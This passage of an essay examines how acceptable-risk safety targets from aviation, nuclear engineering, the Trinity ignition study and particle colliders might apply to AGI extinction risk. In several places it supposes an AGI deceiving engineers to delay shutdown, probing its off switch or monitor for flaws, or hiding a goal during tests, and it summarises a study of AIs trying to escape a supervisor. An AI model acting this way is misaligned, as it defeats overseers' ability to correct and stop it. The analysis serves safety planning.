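which is about 100,000 times the original estimate. Almost all of it comes from the chance that the analysis is wrong, so making the original calculation more precise would barely help.

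This method expresses doubt as another probability. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a thesis by the philosopher Niklas Möller, goes further and includes uncertainty about our own knowledge in the concept of safety. Möller also argued for this in a paper with Hansson and Martin Peterson.

Imagine two AGIs, each with an estimated 1 in 1,000 risk of causing extinction. Many independent teams have arrived at about that figure for the first. For the second, half the experts put the risk at zero and half put it at 1 in 500, which averages out at 1 in 1,000. If safety depends on uncertainty as well as on the estimated risk, the first AGI is safer because its estimates agree.

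If somebody had to switch on one of them today, only the average would seem to matter. But developers can usually wait, and further research might show which experts are right about the disputed AGI, so the uncertainty is a reason to delay.

It is also a reason to add protection that does not depend on the analysis. Engineers do this with safety factors, for example by designing a bridge to hold twice its maximum expected load. Hansson points out that these factors guard partly against human error and unknown types of failure, which engineers can't easily express as probabilities. For an AGI, the equivalent might be an off switch that works even if the developer has completely misunderstood the system's goals.

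### Does extinction belong in the engineering concept?

*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) treats existential risk as an example of concept creep, in which words for harm gradually take on wider meanings. Nick Haslam, the psychologist who introduced the term, gave the example of the word "bullying", which once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children and now also covers shunning adults at work.

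Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' definition of safety and argue that people who work on AI have extended it to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as reduced emotional wellbeing. They do not say whether this is progress overall. A wider concept encourages developers to specify which harms they have considered, but the word "safety" stops being useful if it covers every problem. In his own paper, Habli more bluntly criticises “an unhealthy fixation on existential threats”.

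Extinction is an odd example of concept creep, however, because it would kill everyone, and safety engineers have always tried to prevent deaths. The argument works better for other existential risks, such as a permanent loss of human autonomy, which might not physically injure anyone. The engineering definition has also widened over time, for example to include the environment in 1999.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want AI safety to cover every harm from AI, and they object to restricting the field to engineering methods. They argue that traditional safety engineering has no equivalent of harm from autonomous AI agents, and that an engineers-only field would exclude useful work in philosophy and governance. They also don't want to give extinction automatic priority, and they suspect that work on catastrophes won't be better at reducing harm than other work.

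These views are more compatible than they appear. Fearnley and Habli describe how a concept has grown, while Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend boundaries for a research field. Neither gives a good reason to exclude extinction from Guide 51's definition, which covers any number of deaths. The stronger objection is that the guide's method works best when people can recognise the hazards and compare the product with similar ones.

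### An AGI safety goal based on Guide 51

A goal in the spirit of Guide 51 might read: "Over a stated period, the probability that this AGI causes human extinction, through intended use or foreseeable misuse, is below a level that representatives of the people at risk have accepted." To reflect the British duty, the goal would also state that the developer has taken every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It should also require a stated level of confidence in the estimate because, as Habli stresses, engineers can rarely be certain that a system is free from unacceptable risk.

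Before deployment, a developer could show outsiders its list of hazards, the precautions it has taken and its reasons for rejecting other precautions. It could also show that the accepted level of risk came from a legitimate public process, if one existed. It could not yet show with any confidence that the probability of extinction is below one in a million, or even one in a thousand.

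## One failure in a billion flight hours: how aviation sets and checks a risk target

Aviation regulators want manufacturers to show that each kind of failure that could destroy an airliner will happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. Engineers have argued for more than thirty years about whether anyone can show that a computer system meets this limit.

### Where the number comes from

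The current American version is in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), in which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises manufacturers on how to comply with its safety rule for aircraft systems. The number itself goes back to the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours.
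2. Roughly a tenth of them came from the design of the aircraft's systems, so a new design should cause fewer than one in 10 million hours.
3. Adding up the risk from every hazard was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 "catastrophic failure conditions" and gave each an equal share.

This gives 10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each failure condition. A failure condition is a state that one or more failures put the aircraft in, such as having no working flight controls. The FAA sorts these conditions by severity and allows milder ones to happen more often.

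| Severity | Typical effect | Approximate limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Possible injuries, much more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few serious injuries or deaths, an overloaded crew | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

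Deriving a limit for AGI in the same way would be hard. The British regulators started from the accident rate of aircraft that people were already willing to board, and AGI has no such record. They also had to guess the number of catastrophic conditions. If an aircraft had 1,000 of them instead of 100, all at the limit, its total risk would be ten times what the regulators intended. Nobody knows how many ways an AGI could cause extinction. The FAA's scale also stops at two or more deaths, so extinction would get the same rating as the crash of a small airliner.

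Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that a failure at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would suffer about ten accidents from these failures. The FAA stresses that its figures are not goals for the accident rate, and it keeps them because aircraft designed under its guidance have been acceptably safe in service.

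The FAA also does not rely on the number alone. With rare exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however improbable the manufacturer thinks that failure is. It also does not accept a calculated probability below 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### Three billion hours without a failure

If an aircraft system's true failure rate is r per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). This chance is about 5% when rn is 3, so after n hours without a failure, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 3 billion hours without a failure. One aircraft flying non-stop would need about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand aircraft would need about 342 years.

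Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, or one failure in 10 billion hours on average. At that rate, seeing a single failure would take over a million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

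Fixing bugs as they appear and extrapolating the improvement doesn't save engineers enough time, because the frequent bugs are found first and the rest rarely show up in testing. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment, in which a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

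Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote, much as von Neumann did with logic gates. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing can't establish independence at the level aviation needs either. Two versions might fail together once in 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often, and a century of testing would probably not reveal it.

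Littlewood and Strigini express the limits of testing as a rule for prediction. Someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for t hours without failing should give it a probability of

t / (t + s)

of running for another s hours without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the next 1,000 are a coin toss, and the chance of a further million is about 0.1%.

Computers have become much faster since 1993, and engineers can now run very long tests on simulated hardware. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has extended what testing can show, but say that as the number of tests grows, other doubts dominate, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. They also note that the targets have become stricter. The protection system of one proposed British reactor had to fail no more than once in a billion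 emergencies, 100 times stricter than the equivalent requirement 20 years earlier.

### What regulators accept instead

Manufacturers can calculate the failure rate of a hardware system from the failure rates of its parts. The FAA gives an example with two components, one of which can break unnoticed. If regular checks keep the chance that this component is already broken below 1 in 1,000, and the other component fails less than once in a million hours, then the aircraft will lose both less than once in a billion hours. Engineers can measure each of these figures in a reasonable time. Multiplying them works only if the failures are independent, so manufacturers also have to look for common causes, such as a fire or a power cut that would disable both.

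Software doesn't wear out, and its failures come from design mistakes. The FAA recognises that testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, so it accepts "development assurance" instead. This is a planned series of checks meant to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and finished product. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous the checks have to be. The usual standard for software is DO-178.

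Littlewood and Strigini objected that regulators demand a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can prove it, and then certify the software by some other method that isn't sufficient either. Some people called this description a caricature. But a good development process is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a company's method has produced an ultra-reliable system eight times out of eight. On Littlewood and Strigini's formula, someone with no other information should still give the ninth system a 10% chance of falling short.

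Some engineers reply that putting probabilities on design mistakes makes no sense, and that demanding them encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini respect this worry, but they point out that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another must think it produces safe systems more often, which is already a claim about probability. They would rather regulators admit that confidence is limited. A regulator could then refuse the system, or openly set a less demanding target for its early years, and the public could debate whether that risk was acceptable. This seems right for AGI too, since a strict limit that nobody can check may reassure people more than it should.

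Aviation's results have been good. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that Airbus flight-control systems with diverse software had by then flown for a very long time with apparently no critical failure. But this evidence came after the aircraft entered service. Engineers can have some confidence beforehand when a new design differs only slightly from one that already works, but the first AGI would not be such a design.

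### The 737 MAX and a wrong assumption about pilots

The limit that applies to a failure depends on how severe the manufacturer thinks the failure would be, and that judgement can be wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a sensor that measures the angle of the wings to the oncoming air gave a false reading. Software called MCAS, which relied on that one sensor, repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

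Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow the standard procedure for a runaway tail control. A major failure is allowed to happen about 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one, and a single fault is allowed to cause it. If Boeing had assumed that some crews would not respond in time, the failure would have counted as catastrophic, and relying on a single sensor would not have been acceptable.

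The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but without simulating the sensor failure. On the real flights, the same false reading also set off other alarms, including a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these alarms. A more precise calculation of the sensor's failure rate would not have corrected the mistake about how pilots would react.

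In a 2020 law on aircraft certification, Congress called for manufacturers to document how systems can fail and how quickly pilots respond, and the FAA's current guidance implements this. Manufacturers should now verify that a warning will appear, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA still doesn't consider it feasible to put a probability on pilots' errors.

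AGI developers would need similar assumptions about their own staff. The earlier example of an AGI with a 1 in 5,000 risk of causing extinction assumed that people would regain control 49 times out of 50. A developer might get such a figure from drills in which engineers shut the system down. But in a real emergency the AGI might give the engineers false information or plausible reasons to wait, and a developer whose drills left this out would repeat Boeing's mistake.

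### "Possibly perfect" software

Aviation may have done so well, even though nobody can confirm the target, because careful development often produces software with no serious faults at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose experiments to test a theory of this kind. According to the theory, following a standard gives engineers some confidence that software is free of faults, and they can use that confidence to make a cautious prediction that it will run without failing.

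Littlewood and Rushby call software "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. It may still have harmless bugs. Assessors can't be certain that a program is perfect, but they can estimate the probability from its simplicity, mathematical proofs and clean test results.

Their work grew out of the shutdown system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. A computer system with about 100,000 lines of code can shut the reactor down, and so can a much simpler hard-wired system. The computer system had to fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Suppose assessors also think there is a 1% chance that the simple system has a serious flaw. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that a flawed backup fails every time the computer does. The probability that both fail in an emergency is then at most

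1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Engineers can't safely multiply two ordinary failure rates like this, because an emergency that causes one system to fail is probably difficult for the other too. A flaw in the backup is different because it is either there or not, and knowing that it is there doesn't help predict whether the computer will fail in a particular emergency.

Littlewood and Rushby then add an allowance for mistakes that affect both systems, such as a misunderstanding of how the reactor behaves. They suggest 1 in 100,000, which brings the total to 2 in 100,000. Making the backup ten times less likely to be flawed would reduce the total only to 1.1 in 100,000, because the allowance for shared mistakes would stay the same.

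The probability of perfection is also useful for judging whether a system will last its whole life without failing, a use that *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* specifically mentions. Let q be the probability that a program is flawless, and let f be its failure rate per use if it isn't. The probability that it survives N uses is

q + (1 − q) × (1 − f)^N

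As N grows, the second part shrinks towards zero, but q stays the same.

Suppose assessors think that a small program is 90% likely to be flawless, and that a flawed version would fail about once in 1,000 uses. The program then passes 3,000 tests. A flawed version would pass them all about 5% of the time, so the assessors can raise q from 90% to about 99.5%. The chance that the program survives a million uses is roughly the same. Someone who had no reason to think the program might be flawless, and who applied Littlewood and Strigini's rule to the same 3,000 tests, would put that chance at about 0.3%.

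A "never" claim therefore needs a good chance that the design is flawless, because only then does risk not accumulate with use. But the assessors' initial 90% must come from something other than testing. If a flaw would show up only once in 100,000 uses, the 3,000 tests would probably not reveal it, and passing them would leave the chance of surviving a million uses at about 90%.

It is hard to see what would justify such confidence in an AGI. Littlewood and Rushby reserve the idea for very simple systems, which excludes large neural networks. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also define perfection relative to a specific operating environment, whereas people would use an AGI almost everywhere.

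A small device that cuts an AGI's power is a better candidate. Even then, the Sizewell calculation might not apply, because an AGI, unlike a reactor emergency, could look for flaws in the backup. Suppose an AGI does something dangerous in 1 in 1,000 tasks while its power switch works, and there is a 1% chance that the switch has a flaw. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 100,000 chance per task that the AGI does something dangerous and nobody can stop it. But if the AGI can find the flaw and then act on it, the overall chance of this happening could be up to 1 in 100.

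### What testing could show about an AGI

Robotaxi companies can test their cars over millions of miles because the other cars can keep running after one crashes. No one could run another trial after extinction, so tests can only show that it hasn't happened yet.

If an AGI runs for a year without causing extinction, and there is no other evidence about it, we can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly probability of extinction is below 95%. After ten such years the limit would be 26%, and after a century it would be 3%. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million would take about 3 million years. Even these figures overstate how much the record can show, because anyone alive to check it will find no extinction, however high the risk was.

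A developer could learn more by counting smaller failures, such as attempts to disable a monitor, across many simulated tasks. Littlewood and Rushby think that realistic random testing can support claims of failure rates as low as about 1 in 10,000 per use, which takes 30,000 clean trials by the 3/n rule. If the AGI had 1,000 real opportunities a year to disable its monitor, the chance of at least one attempt could still be nearly 10% a year. A million clean trials would lower that to at most 0.3%. But a widely used AGI might have a million opportunities a year, and it could still make about three attempts a year after passing the same trials.

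Not every attempt would end in extinction, so the risk of extinction would be lower than the risk of an attempt. How much lower depends on whether people could stop the AGI, which these trials would not measure. At best, testing alone could support a claim that an AGI with few opportunities to make a dangerous attempt has a yearly chance of a few in a thousand of making one. It could not support a claim that the risk of extinction is below one in a million.

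Even the few-in-a-thousand figure requires trials that are independent, resemble real use, and involve the same system that people will run. None of these conditions is likely to hold. If a million copies of an AGI share a hidden goal that none of them acts on during tests, a million clean trials may be little better evidence of safety than one. Models can also often tell when they are being tested. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) adds that what frontier systems can do depends on context, prompting and connected tools, so a new tool can make old tests unrepresentative.

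Updates cause a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and that testing can give confidence in the repaired software only after it has run for a long time. A developer who updated an AGI every month would never have more than a month of evidence about the current version. If the AGI learned while people used it, there would be no fixed version to test.

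### An AGI goal modelled on aviation

Aviation's ban on single failures may be more useful for AGI than its numerical target. A goal based on both could read: "No single failure may lead to human extinction, and each known combination of failures that could do so must be extremely improbable." A developer's mistake about what the AGI wants would count as a single failure, so the developer would need protection that works despite that mistake.

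The FAA also treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. This rule would be hard to meet for developers who use AI to oversee AI. A monitor that was a copy of the AGI would share its flaws, so the developer could not count it as a second layer of protection.

Before deployment, a developer could show inspectors which barriers it has, what they have in common, and how staff performed in realistic drills. But it could not use tests to show that the remaining combinations of failures are "extremely improbable". It would have to rely on a theoretical argument, which might contain an error.

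## The atmospheric ignition calculation before the first nuclear test

In the 1940s, some of the physicists building the first atomic bomb feared that it would set the atmosphere on fire. They could not test this without running the risk, so they had to rely on a theoretical argument.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear to a 1942 meeting at Berkeley, where the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a fission bomb might heat the surrounding air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If the energy released by that fusion heated the next layer of air enough to do the same, the reaction could spread around the world.

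Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to discuss the problem with his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled that they decided they needed more experiments. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, who went on to lead the theorists at Los Alamos, worked through the problem himself. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe remembered finding ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

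The first nuclear test, Trinity, took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Nobody had yet measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke think physicists could not then strictly call atmospheric ignition impossible. Bethe told Horgan that he had been completely certain the air would not ignite, and had worried only that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the air would catch fire.

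The fullest surviving calculation is in a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists probably used similar reasoning before Trinity, but the report does not prove exactly what they knew then.

### Heating against cooling

The report compares how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast radiation would cool it:

1. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and release up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller considered this the most dangerous reaction because nitrogen is plentiful and breaks up more easily than oxygen.
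2. The fast nuclei that come out of the reaction collide with other nuclei and heat them. They also pass some energy to electrons.
3. The electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so their energy escapes.

The physicists then calculated a "safety factor" for each temperature:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation ÷ energy gained from fusion

If the ratio of energy lost to energy produced is above 1, the air cools and the reaction dies out. Where the physicists lacked data, they chose the assumption that made ignition more likely. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide with enough energy, and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV.

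Even so, the safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature. It was very large at low temperatures but fell to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. No bomb could have heated enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres, or the fast nuclei would escape before heating it. By the report's figures, heating that much air would require completely fissioning more than a million kilograms of bomb material, even if all the energy went into the air, and the physicists expected at most 1% of it to do so.

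Bethe (1946) calculated the margin under more realistic conditions. He put the temperature of the air or water around a bomb at about a million degrees, well below the 20 million degrees at the centre of a typical star. Even at 20 million degrees, he found, heat loss would exceed the heat produced by the most likely reactions in water by a factor of at least 10²⁶. The margin of 1.6, by contrast, was for an extreme case that no bomb could produce.

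Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their 1946 report less confidently than they began it. They mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they called for more work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure how often nitrogen nuclei fuse. Wiescher and Langanke write that the nuclei fuse less often than the 1946 report assumed.

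### Compton's three in a million

According to a popular story, the physicists calculated a chance of about three in a million that Trinity would destroy the world. The story comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance were "more than approximately three in one million", but calculation put it at "slightly less".

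In Buck's version, three in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, and the calculated risk was slightly lower. Later writers changed the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives it as 3 × 10⁻⁵, or three in 100,000, ten times Buck's figure, though it calls the story apocryphal. Three in a million is the correct figure for the story because Buck's article is its source.

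The story may be wrong. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotes in her article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and questions how much of the interview took place. The physics also gives reason for doubt, because Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated a ratio of cooling to heating, which is not a probability. To turn it into one, somebody would have had to estimate how likely their assumptions were to be wrong, and no record of such an estimate seems to exist.

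If Compton did set this limit, he was using an acceptable-risk definition of safety. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. A few physicists would have secretly accepted that risk on behalf of the whole world.

### Improbable or impossible

Bethe objected to giving any probability. In 1975 the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated Buck's figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and Bethe replied, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

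He had been more cautious earlier. Time quoted him telling a Senate committee soon after the war that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", and in 1946 he wrote that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins". He had some reason to become more confident. By 1976 physicists had measured the fusion rates, and the Soviet Union had exploded a bomb about 2,500 times as powerful as Trinity's. In 1979 two physicists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as the water contains, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, 400,000 times that of the Soviet bomb.

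Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible rested on two assumptions, that the known laws of physics hold and that physicists had considered every relevant reaction. Compton's supposed limit was on risk, and a risk estimate also has to include the chance that one of those assumptions is false. Bethe could therefore have been right that ignition was impossible, while a sensible outsider in July 1945 still put the chance slightly above zero.

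Bethe wrote in 1946 that some scientists might see a remote chance of an error in theoretical physics, although he thought the danger of nuclear war was immeasurably greater. He also considered a new calculation "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved bomb. By the same reasoning, a developer would need a new safety argument for each more capable AGI.

### When the argument itself is wrong

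Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for including the chance of a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A be the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true. A safety report provides only P(X|A). If its authors conclude that the catastrophe is impossible, P(X|A) is zero, but the second half of the formula remains. Suppose that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound, and that the catastrophe would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

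P(X) = 0 × 999/1,000 + 1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

With these values, the risk is at least one in a million, however small the number in the report. Hansson's shipbuilder had the same problem with the unsinkable ship.

Under Compton's supposed limit, the decision would have depended on how often careful physicists make mistakes. A risk of one in a million would have been just within the limit. But if there had been a 1 in 200 chance that the physicists' argument was unsound, the risk would have been five in a million, and by his own rule Compton should have stopped the project.

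Ord and colleagues think that an error rate of 1 in 1,000 is optimistic for many arguments. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true error rate is probably higher, although physics may be more reliable than medicine.

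"Probing the Improbable" divides mistakes into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The model may leave something out. Or the calculation may contain an error, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Their example of a faulty model is Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. They had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

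An error of that size in the ignition calculation would have wiped out a safety factor of 1.6, though not one of 10²⁶. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the designers of Castle Bravo were trying to predict the yield accurately, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated the danger. But exaggerating the known reactions gives little protection against a reaction that nobody has considered. Wiescher and Langanke point out that the ignition report did miss one, in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. This reaction can't ignite the air, but nuclear tests had roughly doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere by the 1960s.

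The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), which is usually a guess. For atmospheric ignition, a value of 1 in 1,000 seems too high. An error in one step of the argument would not have made the atmosphere ignite, because the bomb would still have been far too small to heat enough air.

Some critics also object that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the risks cancel out. The objection matters less for AI. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities of disaster people claim for AI are "very far from tiny". If an analysis put an AGI's extinction risk at 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw in the analysis would hardly change the figure.

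### Colliders and cosmic rays

Physicists faced a similar question when they built large particle colliders. Critics feared that a collider might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert all ordinary matter into more strangelets.

Safety reviewers could point out that collisions like those in a collider already happen in nature. Cosmic rays constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and have not destroyed them.

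This argument had to be repaired twice, first because anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon will be moving very fast and might pass straight through, while two beams that collide head-on can create something slow enough to stay. Reviewers for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), in the United States, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Magnetic fields would slow any strangelets from these collisions, and forming stars would absorb them. If the strangelets were dangerous, the stars would blow up, and astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The reviewers concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year. But Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the reviewers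 calculated.

The second problem was that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005 and calculated a new limit of less than one in a trillion per year. The risk turned out lower than the reviewers had said, but by then RHIC had been running for five years with a flawed safety argument.

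For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano built an argument in layers:

- Several theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately.
- If they didn't evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge. The Earth would then have trapped black holes made by cosmic rays long ago, and it has survived.
- If they lost their charge, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

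Each layer is needed only if the previous ones fail. They aren't fully independent, because all three draw on some of the same physics, but together they are much stronger than any one alone.

Giddings and Mangano published no probability, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. The paper argues that such a number means little, because the chance that it is wrong is much larger than the number.

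Ord and colleagues praised the layered argument but did not think it settled the matter. They considered a hypothetical limit of 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, staying within that limit would require the chance of disaster given an unsound argument to be below 0.15%, and nobody had shown that it was.

### The "Compton constant"

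Engels and colleagues, including Tegmark, want AI developers to make a calculation like the one in the Compton story. They define the Compton constant as the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. Loss of control is a broader event than extinction.

"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" studies a plan in which a trusted AI supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises a still stronger one, and so on. The paper estimates each step's chance of success from contests in which one AI tries to escape supervision or deceive its supervisor. Because every step has to succeed, it multiplies these chances together.

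The main example is an AI rated 400 points above the first supervisor on the scale used in chess, a gap at which the stronger player would win about ten games out of eleven. The plan succeeded about half the time in the most favourable type of contest and about a tenth in the least favourable. Even the higher figure is not very encouraging, because random guessing would also be right half the time in that contest.

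These numbers do not estimate the Compton constant for any real system. Engels and colleagues assume that the steps are independent and that the trends they measured in existing models continue in stronger ones. The AIs in their contests misbehaved because the researchers told them to, and a system with its own reasons to escape might act differently. The researchers say their method would need more realistic contests before it could estimate the real risk. The constant also covers only one attempt at supervision, and the risk would grow with repeated attempts.

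Even a realistic version would give only P(X|A), the risk if the model is sound. If the model left out a way for the AI to escape, as the Castle Bravo model left out a reaction, the true risk could be much higher.

### Why physicists could say "never"

Bethe could make a strong claim about the atmosphere partly because air contains only a few common kinds of nuclei, so physicists could list the reactions that might matter. Nobody has a comparable list of the ways an AGI could cause extinction.

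Physicists were also applying their theory to familiar conditions. Bethe stressed that the energies involved were below those that laboratories normally used, and that he would have been much more cautious about higher ones. AGI developers have to make a riskier kind of prediction, from weaker systems they have studied to a stronger one they haven't.

The physicists' calculation left a safety margin even under pessimistic assumptions. The equivalent assumption for an AGI is that it wants to kill everyone and is very good at finding ways to do so. Under that assumption, the only safety margin would come from whatever stopped it from acting.

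Physicists also had some evidence from nature. Cosmic rays served as natural trials for the colliders, and stars provided similar evidence for the bomb because they contain the same elements as air and water at higher temperatures without exploding. Bethe treated the stars only as supporting evidence, because physicists knew their internal temperatures from theory. AGI has no natural examples to observe, and the closest case may be human intelligence, which has not been safe for many other species.

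Finally, nitrogen does not look for flaws in a safety argument, as an AGI might.

An AGI as a whole meets none of these conditions, but some of the equipment around it does. A chip physically cannot compute without electricity, and an engineer can calculate an upper limit on how much computing a data centre can do with a given power supply. Those are real "never" claims, but they don't cover what people do with the AGI's answers.

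An AGI goal modeled on the ignition report would be to show, by at least two independent arguments, that an AGI cannot cause human extinction even if every unknown takes its most dangerous plausible value. Before deployment, a developer could publish its assumptions, ask outsiders to repeat the calculations, and pay a team of critics to look for a disaster that the argument misses, as Ord and colleagues recommend. The developer could not yet show that it had met the goal, because nobody knows how to bound the unknowns. Arguments about AGI also rest on much less theory and evidence than arguments about nitrogen, so they probably fail far more often than one time in 1,000.

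## Proposed limits on the probability that AGI kills everyone

The three-in-a-million limit that Compton supposedly set for the Trinity test lies between two limits that researchers have proposed for AGI. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute followed his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. In 2025 Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard textbook on AI, put an acceptable chance of extinction between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

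Soares and Russell both define safety as acceptable risk, and each gives the numerical limit that Guide 51 leaves out. Soares's limit is at least 50 million times Russell's, although both think AGI could well kill everyone. Much of the gap arises because Soares compares AGI with a world where somebody else will otherwise build a deadly one, while Russell compares it with a world without one.

### Why Soares would accept 50%

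Soares expects that, on its present course, humanity will destroy itself with an AGI whose goals its builders failed to control. Suppose he is right, and there is a 90% chance that some careless developer's AGI will kill everyone. A more careful developer has an AGI that is equally likely to kill everyone or end the danger for good. Switching it on cuts the risk from 90% to 50%. But if the danger from other developers were only 10%, switching it on would raise the risk to 50%. Soares's limit therefore makes sense only for somebody who is very pessimistic and doubts that governments will stop the other developers.

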